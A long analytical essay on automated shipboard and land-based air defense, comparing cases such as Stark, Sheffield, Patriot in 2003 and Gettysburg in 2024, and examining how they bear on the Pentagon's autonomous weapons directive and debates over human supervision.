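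Missouri's own crew switched four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, and none of them fired, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. On Vincennes, one of the two Phalanxes had been out of order, and the other had been in automatic with "hold fire" on, a setting that blocked it from shooting.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them. At first a Japanese navy official suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). But the Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before contacting the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according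 to the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

An officer therefore gave the order to fire, but Phalanx was aimed at the plane instead of the target behind it. Officials disagreed about how far apart the plane and the target were. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives one estimate of about 2.5 miles and another of 100 meters. If the shorter figure is right, the exercise left very little room for error. Either way, requiring a human order did not protect the aircraft, because the officer gave it without checking what the gun was tracking.

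### Patriot in 2003

The clearest failures of automatic air defense happened on land. Patriot is the American army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) counts both among the system's eleven ballistic missile engagements in that war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automated air defense.

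Like Aegis, Patriot has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. According to a contractor's engineer, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects at that altitude resemble a nuclear missile. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised against using the automatic mode, but it grew to trust that mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

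In the Tornado case, the system misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Given that classification, the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense.

Commanders then wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic but put the launchers in standby, where they could not fire. Later, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the system in automatic, making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. The interceptor flew toward the false track, turned on its seeker and found the F-18.

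For a ship like Stark, the most attractive option is to keep a weapon in standby and switch it to automatic when danger appears, but the crew needs to know exactly what the weapon will do when they switch it. Missouri's guns did not fire after the switch because no target met their criteria. When Patriot was switched to automatic, it launched a missile at a target the system had already selected.

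An Army board recommended a reprimand for the headquarters officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in during the one minute when it goes wrong. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defense, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

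### USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy's investigation found that Gettysburg's watch believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown", and the watch took them for anti-ship missiles at a time when Houthi forces were firing real ones. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network for sharing aircraft positions had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and that the equipment for telling friend from foe had been unreliable for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg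 Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account that this equipment failed an average of 11 times a day. Investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire during the almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The published findings attribute the shots to human error and failing equipment, not to an automatic setting. Automation still played a part, since the crew believed its identification equipment was working when it was not. An automatic weapon relying on the same equipment could also have fired at the wrong target, probably sooner.

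### How sure a crew should be before firing

A simple formula helps to compare the cost of a missed attack with the cost of a false engagement. Let p be the probability that a contact is attacking. Let L be the number of people who die if it is attacking and the ship does not fire, and F the number who die if the ship fires and the contact was harmless. The expected loss from holding fire is pL. The expected loss from firing is (1 − p)F. Firing costs fewer lives when

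pL > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + L)

If F is the 290 deaths on Flight 655 and L is the 37 on Stark, the threshold for firing is 290/327, or about 0.89. A crew that might be looking at an airliner should therefore be nearly 90 percent sure that the aircraft is attacking before firing.

The formula assumes that an attack always succeeds if the ship holds fire and always fails if the ship shoots. It counts an enemy pilot's life the same as a sailor's or a passenger's, and ignores the political consequences of a mistake. A navy could reasonably give more weight to its own crew. If it counted each sailor as heavily as ten other people, the threshold would fall to 0.44. The formula also allows only two choices, while a real crew can warn, turn, launch chaff or wait.

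Even so, it explains why the F-14 report was so harmful. An F-14 carries two people, so if Rogers was certain of the type, F was 2 and the threshold was only 0.05. Suppose that, before considering the day's evidence, he gave such an aircraft a 1 percent chance of attacking. To justify shooting at a fighter, the evidence needed to be about 5 times as likely from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft. For an airliner, it needed to be nearly 800 times as likely.

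The mere possibility that the contact was an airliner was enough to raise the threshold, and one of his officers did say it was possibly a commercial plane. The second row of the table assumes a 10 percent chance that the contact, if harmless, was an airliner with 290 people aboard.

| What the contact is, if it is not attacking | F | Fire when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An airliner | 290 | 0.89 |
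| Probably a fighter, with a 1 in 10 chance of an airliner | 30.8 | 0.45 |
| Certainly a fighter with two people aboard | 2 | 0.05 |
| Usually a false echo or drone, with a 1 in 10 chance of a two-seat jet | 0.2 | 0.005 |

The option to wait raises the threshold further. Suppose a ship that fires now has time for two shots and a 91 percent chance of stopping an attacker, while a ship that waits gets one shot and a 70 percent chance. Compared with waiting, firing now saves only 21 percent of L, or about 8 lives. For a possible airliner, the threshold for firing immediately becomes 0.97. Rogers could not wait much longer, though. His missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and he believed the aircraft might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

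### Why missiles and aircraft need different rules

The last row of the table roughly describes Phalanx when something small, low and fast is a mile or two away and heading for the ship. The threshold is tiny because few people are likely to die if the object turns out to be harmless. Waiting has almost no value, since the ship is seconds from being hit. The probability of an attack is also high, because few harmless objects behave this way. Stray rounds can still kill someone on a nearby ship, as happened on USS Iwo Jima. If each false engagement killed one person on average, the threshold would rise to about 0.03, which is still very low.

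At close range, there may be little to debate. In June 2025, the destroyer Thomas Hudner was defending Israel when one of its missiles hit an attack drone less than a mile away. A second drone behind it was already too close for missiles. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), the ship's combat system selected its 5-inch gun, and the third shot hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship.

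Automatic fire at aircraft is much harder to justify. An aircraft may be full of people, and most aircraft a ship detects are harmless. In 1988 more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Persian Gulf every week. If every flight came within range of a ship, and an automatic rule wrongly matched one in 10,000, ships would shoot down an airliner about every ten weeks. That would be far worse than the danger the rule was meant to prevent, even if the rule would have saved Stark.

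A navy could therefore allow automatic fire at missiles and forbid it at aircraft without contradicting itself. But the weapon acts on how a target is classified, so if a crewed aircraft is classified as a missile, the low threshold for firing at missiles applies to it. Patriot shot down a Tornado that had been classified as a missile, and Gettysburg's watch also mistook friendly jets for missiles.

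The best protection is to limit automatic fire to conditions that an aircraft rarely meets. A gun that opens fire at two miles cannot hit an airliner climbing through 13,000 feet eight miles away. Firing only at targets faster than 500 knots excludes most airliners, since an Airbus like Flight 655 normally cruised at 450 to 460. A friendly fighter making a low, fast run at the ship could still meet every condition, so someone has to keep friendly pilots from flying that way while the gun is in automatic.

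## Other warships that did or did not defend themselves in time

For the most part, slow decisions don't explain why warships hit by missiles failed to defend themselves. Missiles hit the British destroyer Sheffield in 1982, Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette Hanit in 2006 before anyone aboard had fired a weapon or a decoy. All three crews were unprepared for a missile, and for most of the time available nobody in charge was considering whether to shoot at one.

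### Coontz, three days before Stark

The closest comparison is the destroyer Coontz, which was in the same force as the Stark and whose crew encountered the same kind of jet in the same week. The U.S. Naval Institute reported that the crew challenged the Iraqi pilot by radio at 39 miles, then turned the ship and readied a missile and chaff while they waited for his answer.

On 17 May, the jet that attacked Stark came within 39 miles of the ship shortly before 2104. If Lieutenant Moncrief's watch had taken the same steps then, they would have had about three minutes before the pilot fired and about five before the first missile hit, which is ample time.

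People made all the decisions on Coontz, and none was a decision to shoot. The officers could reverse each step if the aircraft turned out to be harmless, so they didn't need to be sure it was a threat before they acted. That probably explains their speed better than any difference in temperament.

But the pilot never turned toward Coontz. The precautions may have deterred him, or he may never have intended to attack. The incident is good evidence that a human crew could get ready in time, but it doesn't show what would have happened once an Exocet was in the air.

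Stark's captain may have heard about this encounter, since it was probably one of the flights covered at the briefing he attended on 16 May.

### Sheffield and Glasgow

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets, each carrying one Exocet missile, approached three British destroyers that were screening the fleet's aircraft carriers. Two of the destroyers, Sheffield and Glasgow, were of the same class. Glasgow's crew warned the rest of the fleet but was the only crew to act on the warnings.

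Naval Gazing's *The Falklands War Part 9* (2018) gives the times for the attack on Sheffield. At 1356 Glasgow's radar-warning receiver picked up three sweeps of an attacking jet's radar, and Glasgow's crew sent out a warning by radio. They detected two more sweeps a minute and a half later, then saw the jets on their own radar. At 1400 they reported the contacts, went to action stations and fired chaff. The pilots launched their missiles at 1402. About a minute later, one hit Sheffield and started fires that its crew could not control. Twenty men died, and the ship sank six days later.

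Sheffield's crew had about seven minutes between the first warning and the impact. Stark's crew had about as long between the jet's first radar lock and the first hit. Neither crew fired a weapon or a decoy in that time.

Several things had gone wrong on Sheffield by 1356 hours. The crew was using a satellite terminal that interfered with the radar-warning receiver, so the receiver was off. Half the crew was at its stations, as was normal when an attack was thought probable but had not begun. Beedall writes in *Peace and the Royal Navy* that the officer responsible for air defense was having coffee in the wardroom and that his assistant had gone to the toilet. Stark's Phalanx operator had left his post for the same reason as the assistant. Neither Sheffield's captain nor his second in command was in the operations room, and neither had experience of air defense or of that class of ship.

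The most damaging error was made aboard the carrier Invincible, where the officer coordinating air defense judged Glasgow's report to be a false alarm. There had been many false alarms in the previous days because the jets' radar closely resembled that of another Argentine aircraft, and that day unusual atmospheric conditions were putting realistic false tracks on radar screens. According to the British official history, which Naval Gazing's author cites in a comment under the post, the coordinator would not accept the report without confirmation from a second ship. Sheffield was the obvious ship to ask, but its receiver was off, so it could not have confirmed the report. The lack of confirmation still seems to have counted against the warning.

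An officer who has been told that a contact is spurious won't fire at it, however quickly he thinks. The false alarms led the British to discount a real threat, as hundreds of uneventful Iraqi flights later led the Americans to do.

In the last minute, Sheffield's crew seems to have hesitated. Men aboard saw the smoke of the launch almost at once, but according to Beedall, the inquiry found that officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" by the missiles and did not broadcast a warning. After someone shut down the satellite terminal, the receiver picked up the missile's own radar. A chaff launcher connected to that receiver could have fired immediately, without waiting for anyone on the bridge to act. This may be the strongest argument for automation in any of these cases, specifically for automating a decoy. It depends on disputed evidence, however. Naval Gazing warns that accounts of those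 moments differ greatly, and that some describe a crew responding reasonably in the time it had.

Sheffield had no Phalanx, only long-range missiles that could not respond in time and two manually operated 20 mm guns. According to Naval Gazing, a Phalanx would probably have shot the Exocet down. The Royal Navy hurriedly bought the gun after the war. But a Phalanx would have helped only if the crew had left it ready to fire during what they took to be another false alarm. Stark had one, and it was in standby. British Harriers were patrolling over the fleet on 4 May, so Sheffield's captain would have had the same reason to avoid automatic mode that Captain Brindel later gave.

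The official Board of Inquiry thought the attack might have failed "if all the right reactions had been taken quickly", in the words Beedall quotes. According to the archive's summary, *Countermeasures to Exocet*, a Ministry of Defence naval minute, lists chaff, jamming by helicopter and the need for early warning, and describes "hard kill" weapons, which destroy a missile in flight, as ineffective. It is unclear from the summary whether this judgment applied to all such weapons or only to those the fleet then had.

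The evidence doesn't establish that the crew's alertness saved Glasgow. The pilots turned away from Glasgow and toward Sheffield before they fired, for unknown reasons, so there may have been no missile for Glasgow's chaff to deceive. *Death of the 42s*, by Donnelly and Willis, gives a different order of events, in which Glasgow's crew fired chaff only after detecting the missiles. On either account, the crew recognized the attack and responded. By Naval Gazing's times, they took about four minutes from the first radar sweep to the chaff. That would be too slow against a missile already at the horizon, but it was quick enough here because the crew began responding when they detected the aircraft.

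### Crews who were alert and lost anyway

Eight days later, on 12 May, Glasgow was working with the frigate Brilliant, which carried short-range Sea Wolf missiles, when four Argentine Skyhawks attacked at low level. Glasgow's long-range missile system had failed and its main gun had jammed, so its crew had only light machine guns. Brilliant shot down two of the jets, and a third hit the sea while dodging a missile. But when a second group attacked, Sea Wolf, designed to hit missiles flying straight, could not lock on to the weaving jets. A bomb passed right through Glasgow's engine room, and the damaged ship returned to Britain.

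On 25 May the destroyer Coventry and the frigate Broadsword were trying the same combination. Donnelly and Willis write that Coventry's missiles could not lock on to the low-flying jets, and that Broadsword's Sea Wolf failed on the first attack, possibly because shells from Coventry's gun confused it. Both systems failed again on the second attack. Three bombs hit Coventry, killing 19 men, and the ship sank within about half an hour.

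These were bombing attacks that the crews knew were coming, so officers did not need to be convinced of the threat. An automatic setting would have made no difference, because the weapons could not lock on to their targets and so could not fire at them usefully in any mode. Coventry's sinking is therefore evidence against the idea that ships are usually lost because of slow decisions.

In December 1937 Japanese aircraft bombed the American gunboat Panay on the Yangtze River while it was evacuating embassy staff and other foreigners from Nanking, and it sank the same afternoon. Miller records that the crew ran to their eight machine guns before anyone sounded the alarm, but the guns could not point forward and had no sights suited to aircraft. The ship's two larger guns were never loaded. The crew had not practiced with any of the guns since July, and they were on a Sunday holiday routine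 that day, although Japanese shells had followed the ship upriver the day before.

Miller's other example is the frigate Chesapeake, which a British warship attacked off Virginia in 1807. Its officers had far more warning than Moncrief did, because a British messenger first came aboard with a written demand to search for deserters. Baggage and stores were still lying across the gun decks when the firing started, and the gunners couldn't find their matches. They fired only one shot, after the surrender, lit with a coal from the galley. The crew was too unprepared to defend the ship, whatever its captain had decided.

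### Hanit

On 14 July 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah, a missile fired from the Lebanese shore hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. Hanit was much better armed against missiles than Sheffield or Stark, with defensive missiles as well as a Phalanx, but its missile defenses were not switched on. The Israeli navy had not expected Hezbollah to have such a weapon.

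This case is awkward for both sides of the argument about automatic fire. A Phalanx in automatic mode might well have hit a single subsonic missile. But the navy had already installed the weapon, and the ship was at war a few miles from an enemy coast. The crew had no reason to think they needed the weapon. A rule that such guns stay in automatic near any hostile coast would have solved that problem, but it would have put Israeli aircraft over Lebanon and the nearby sea in more danger.

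### Ships that stopped the missile

In October 2016 Houthi forces in Yemen fired cruise missiles at the destroyer Mason and two other American ships in the Red Sea. According to Miller, the crews defended themselves successfully in each attack, without casualties or damage. The ships were in roughly Stark's position, on routine patrol in international waters near a war between others. The Naval Institute's author had doubted in 1988 that a peacetime navy could keep its crews mentally ready for combat. Mason's defense suggests that it can, at least when the crew knows that someone nearby is shooting at ships. Miller considered the successful defense an anomaly. He does not say which mode the weapons were in or who ordered them to fire.

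On 30 January 2024, a Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Ziezulewicz (2024) reports this in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, citing a senior defense official. The official would not say why the crew used the Phalanx when destroyers carry several weapons with much longer range, and rejected the idea that Houthi attacks were becoming more sophisticated.

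A missile as fast as an Exocet covers that last mile in six seconds, so nobody who first noticed it at one mile could have decided to fire and given the order in time for the gun to work. But the gun may still have been in manual mode, because an operator at the panel who was expecting an attack could have approved the shot while the missile was two or three miles away. The official's account is consistent with either mode. The Houthis had been firing at ships for months by then, so this ship was at least as likely as any other to have an operator at the panel.

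Gravely showed that the Phalanx gun can stop a real missile in combat, which Stark had left open. But a modern Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, 50 percent more than Stark's, and Gravely's faced only one missile, from a direction it could evidently cover. Something may also have gone wrong earlier in Gravely's defense. The gun may have made up for an officer's delay in firing the longer-range missiles, the kind of delay that people blame for Stark, or for an equipment failure if those missiles were fired and missed. The official did not say whether either happened.

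The destroyer Thomas Hudner also fell back on a gun at very short range when it shot down a drone in June 2025. The ship's combat system chose the weapon, but it is unclear who authorized the firing, and an officer may still have fired the gun.

### The cases side by side

| Ship | Warning | Readiness | Weapon mode | Who decided | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheffield, 1982 | About 7 minutes | Half the crew at stations, warning receiver off | Manual guns, no Phalanx | A coordinator on Invincible dismissed the report; nobody aboard ordered a defense | One hit, 20 killed, ship sank |
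| Glasgow, 4 May 1982 | About 6 minutes before the launch | Action stations, chaff fired | Human control | The ship's crew | Not hit; the pilots turned toward Sheffield |
| Coontz, 1987 | Jet at 39 miles | Missile on launcher, chaff armed, ship broadside | Human control | The ship's crew | Pilot never turned toward the ship |
| Stark, 1987 | Over an hour for the jet, about 2 minutes for the first missile | Two weapons posts empty, chaff armed too late | Phalanx in standby | The tactical action officer delayed the warning; nobody ordered fire | Two hits, 37 killed |
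| Hanit, 2006 | Unclear | No missile expected | Defenses off | No known order to fire | One hit, 4 killed |
| Mason, 2016 | Unclear | Ready | Unclear | Unclear | Not hit |
| Gravely, 2024 | Unclear | Ready | Phalanx, mode unclear | Unclear | Missile destroyed within a mile |
| Thomas Hudner, 2025 | Unclear | Ready | Computer selected the gun | Unclear who authorized fire | Drone destroyed a few hundred feet away |

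The ships that were hit differed from the others much more clearly in readiness than in how quickly anyone made a decision. The mode column supports no conclusion, because it is blank or ambiguous for all three ships that shot something down. Eight ships is also a very small sample, and historians remember them because something dramatic happened. Coventry would not fit the pattern if the table included bombing attacks.

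The public record has more gaps for successful defenses than for losses. After a loss, a navy questions everyone involved, and some of the testimony eventually comes out, though slowly. MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006) reported that the British government released the inquiry's findings 24 years after the attack but withheld the witness statements and anything likely to harm the effectiveness of the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's *Board of Inquiry*, the copy that the fleet commander forwarded with his own conclusions, stayed classified until September 2017. After a success, the only public account may be a few sentences from an official who won't be named.

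If Gravely's officers hesitated for half a minute before the gun shot down the missile, the public would probably never find out, and hesitation would still seem to happen only on ships that get hit. Secrecy could also be hiding evidence on the other side. Crews in the Red Sea may have kept their weapons in automatic for weeks at a time and survived because of it. The Navy presumably knows, since modern combat systems record their settings and their operators' actions, as those on Vincennes did in 1988. Researchers would learn far more about human delay by comparing those recordings, including the ones from engagements that went well, than by studying Stark again.

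## The Stark argument in the debate over autonomous weapons

Nobody outside the Navy can check how often automatic fire has saved a ship, but American policy has treated automatic ship defense as a special case since November 2012. That month the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers weapons that can choose their own targets. Most such weapons need two extra rounds of approval from senior officials, but automatic defenses aboard a crewed ship do not. Even some people who want tighter limits on autonomous weapons accept that exception, though they disagree with the Pentagon about what else it justifies.

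### The exception for ship defense

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that a person has selected. Phalanx is semi-autonomous in manual mode and autonomous in automatic mode, even when someone is watching it.

Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. The 2012 text waived this for a weapon that met four conditions:

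- A person supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It does not select people as targets.
- It is for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which roughly means attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers.
- It protects a crewed base, or it is aboard the crewed ship or vehicle that it protects.

Stark's Phalanx in automatic mode would have met all four conditions once the Exocets were in the air. The Iraqi jet fits them less well, since it was on the ship's radar for about eleven minutes.

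The exception extends beyond missiles, though. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes Phalanx as protecting ships from "missiles, aircraft, or something else" and treats the whole gun as exempt. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, which makes his reading more credible. On that reading, the exception includes crewed aircraft, against which automatic fire is hardest to justify. Keeping the gun from firing at friendly jets then depends on the captain, the rules of engagement and the gun's speed settings.

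By 2012 Phalanx had been in service for 32 years, so the exception described existing Navy practice. Horowitz explains that the ordinary review process was enough to make such defenses safe. Neither version of the directive cites Stark or any other attack as a reason. The closest thing to a Stark argument is in the glossary of the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which says that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." Leaving a gun in standby prevents it from firing at the wrong target, but also from stopping missiles.

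Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. The directive also requires all autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. Horowitz confirms that the revision's drafters left it out on purpose. Many people, including some officers, have still taken the directive to mean that a person must approve each shot.

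### How the exception grew

The 2023 revision considerably widened the directive's exception for defensive weapons, but its changes to the directive as a whole were modest. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the revision clarified the policy without changing much of substance, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found no radical change.

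| | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | "Materiel", meaning equipment |
| Crewed ships and vehicles | The weapon must be on board | The weapon may be on board or elsewhere on a network |
| Crewed bases | Static defense | Static defense, including by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Uncrewed ships and vehicles | Not covered | Covered when deployed on operations |
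| Must the attack be fast or massed? | Yes | Yes for crewed ships and bases, but the clause on uncrewed ones has no such condition |

The last two rows are the least like the Stark case. The usual argument for automatic ship defense is that sailors will die if the weapon waits for an order. An uncrewed boat has no sailors aboard, and under the 2023 text its weapon can qualify for the exception even when there is plenty of time to ask for an order.

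In the formula for deciding when to fire, L is the number of people a successful attack would kill. On an uncrewed boat L is zero, so the threshold F / (F + L) is 1. If only lives count, the boat should never fire at a target that might have anyone in it. A navy could still decide that the boat's mission is worth some risk to others, but it could not justify that risk by the need to protect a crew.

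Supervision is also weaker when nobody is aboard, because the supervisor depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The 2012 policy barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing targets by themselves if communications failed. The policy section of the 2023 text does not repeat this rule.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum does not mention defensive weapons, so it does not indicate whether the exception will change.

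Outside writers disagree about what the update should change. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. That would fit the history of ship defense, since Aegis is such a chain and most of the failures on Stark involved the people and equipment between the radar and the gun.

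Most of the current dispute is about offensive weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027 and to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one headquarters.

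### Who cites Stark, and who cites Phalanx

Naval writers draw different lessons from Stark. Whitely, the engineer who worked on later ship defenses, thought it showed the need for an instant response, the only lesson of the three here that points toward automatic fire. Miller, a naval officer, used it to warn crews against treating any patrol as routine. Researchers in the Navy's program on decisions under stress saw it as a reason to improve training and displays.

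Writers on autonomous weapons policy tend to cite the weapons themselves rather than Stark. Horowitz uses Phalanx as his example and does not mention Stark. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military robotics at the Center for a New American Security, named Aegis and Patriot, but not Stark, in an interview with Army AL&T, the Army's acquisition magazine. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper by ARI, lists only Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and a family of drones that circle an area looking for targets as precedents. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the Army War College, calls rapid defense against incoming missiles "a generally accepted battlefield necessity".

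None of these passages depends on the claim that a human hesitated on Stark and a machine would have saved the ship. Phalanx shows only that navies have accepted automatic fire for decades. The attack on Stark could be used to argue for accepting it, but anyone making that argument would also have to account for the gun's blind arc, its faulty wiring and the fact that nobody took it out of standby.

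Stark is an awkward case for Horowitz. He writes that a person normally controls Phalanx directly, and that the operator can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a human can handle. He finds human judgment in the commander who authorizes use of the gun and in the operator who switches it to automatic. But the operator he describes is at the panel and knows an attack has begun, whereas on Stark the operator had left his post and the officers in the room did not know missiles were coming.

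Horowitz also writes that the Navy has used Phalanx "safely for decades". That is too strong, because one of these guns killed an officer aboard the USS Iwo Jima in 1989, and another, in automatic mode, hit the battleship Missouri in 1991. But known accidents are few for a weapon that has been on so many ships for so long, so a milder claim would be accurate.

### From defending a ship to hunting for targets

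The argument for going further is roughly that armed forces have let weapons choose targets for decades, and people accepted this because a responsible person decided when to switch the weapon on and within what limits. On this view, someone who sends out a drone to find and attack enemy vehicles makes the same kind of decision, so the drone is not a new moral problem and needs testing and rules like any other weapon.

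Horowitz makes the case through a series of examples. After Phalanx, he considers an air-to-air missile with an AI-guided seeker, which looks for a target once a pilot has launched it and can't be called back. He points out that pilots already fire radar-guided missiles in much the same way, and that the new one just has a smarter seeker. He then considers an uncrewed aircraft that a commander authorizes to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. His last example is an autonomous tank, which he thinks would need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission, because the ground is full of things that are hard to tell apart. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

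Horowitz does not propose extending the exception for defensive systems such as Phalanx to weapons that hunt for targets. The aircraft and the tank would both have to pass the extra reviews, and he thinks software is much further from identifying individual combatants than from identifying ships or planes.

Deveraux reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop causes confusion, because a person is always involved, if only in designing the weapon and giving it a mission. He treats missile defense as teamwork between people and machines, and distinguishes it from autonomous weapons. Yet he also cites it as one of three kinds of mission in which the American military has already handed part of the use of lethal force to machines. The other two are hunting for important targets and denying ground with mines. If missile defense does not involve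 autonomous weapons, it is a weak precedent for using them, and his argument depends more on the other two.

Scharre accepts that the reaction to incoming missiles has to be automated, but he rejects extending that argument to weapons that hunt for targets. He told Army AL&T that a robotic system hunting for targets with nobody supervising it is "extremely different". The equivalent with Aegis, he said, would be to set it to fully automatic, point the ship at enemy territory and have everybody get off. Aegis and Patriot have had accidents, but their crews could take back control at once. He didn't argue that a hunting weapon would be illegal, but compared it to a hand grenade with a half-second fuze, which he said would be legal to make but a bad idea.

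A hypothetical example illustrates his worry. Suppose 30 drones, each with one warhead, hunt for two hours. A software error makes them mistake a common type of friendly truck for an enemy missile launcher, and each drone comes across such a truck once an hour on average. If a supervisor can halt all the drones within a minute of the first mistake, they destroy one or two friendly trucks. If nobody can halt them, about 26 of the drones will attack a friendly truck.

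A defender of such weapons can answer that commanders would limit the hunt beforehand. The 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If the drones in the example hunted for only ten minutes, about five would attack a friendly truck. That is a large improvement, but still about three times as many as under supervision, and the drones would also find fewer enemy launchers. Limits set in advance can therefore partly replace supervision, but they replace less of it when the weapon's freedom is more useful.

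This objection is weaker against Horowitz's homing missile than against his uncrewed aircraft. The missile can make only one mistake, within about a minute, in an area of sky that a pilot has just chosen. In that respect it is more like Phalanx than a drone that searches for hours.

### A different kind of software

ARI objects to the precedent for another reason. It accepts that autonomy in weapons is about half a century old, but holds that the old systems were a different kind of technology. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, so the same input always produces the same result, and investigators can trace what went wrong. Engineers train a machine-learning model on examples instead of writing its decision rules, and the model can be confidently wrong in conditions unlike its training data. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do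 poorly on Russian or German landscapes.

The Phalanx gun checks targets against criteria that people set, such as a minimum speed. If that minimum is 500 knots, a captain can know that it excludes a slower airliner. Nobody can get an equivalent guarantee by inspecting a trained model, so its owner has to test it on many airliners and hope that the next one resembles them.

The contrast between fixed rules and trained models has limits. Fixed rules did not prevent the deadly Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and a trained model might have been better at telling a Tornado from a missile. Officers can also put a fixed rule around a trained model, such as forbidding it to fire at anything slower than 500 knots. But Phalanx's imperfect safety record comes from a simple computer that looks for small, fast objects over open water, so it is very weak evidence about a trained model picking out trucks in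 a town.

### Whether supervision amounts to control

Critics of autonomous weapons also use the air-defense precedent to support their own case. They argue that if an operator has only a few seconds and almost always trusts the machine, human supervision is a formality. Once armed forces call that human control, they can apply the same low standard to other weapons. ARI argues that "human on the loop" oversight fails in realistic conditions because people tend to trust machines too readily and machines work faster than people can think. Hawley reached much the same conclusion about Patriot crews.

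Naval defense gives this criticism some support. Under the directive, a supervised weapon must let its operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Phalanx on Stark could fire 50 rounds a second. An operator who took two seconds to recognize a mistake and stop the gun would have let it fire 100 rounds.

So supervision of a fast defensive weapon mostly prevents repeated mistakes, not the first one. That is still very valuable, because in the example above it is the difference between one or two friendly trucks and 26. But it works only if the supervisors notice what is happening. In the 2024 Gettysburg case, people decided to fire on friendly jets, and the strike group's watch still did not order a cease-fire in almost five minutes.

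Defenders reply that it makes little sense to judge human control by the last ten seconds, because the important human decisions come earlier. An officer chooses the weapon's mode, the sector it covers and the minimum speed of a target, and can think about these choices in advance. Deveraux states this view most strongly, writing that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where and when to use them.

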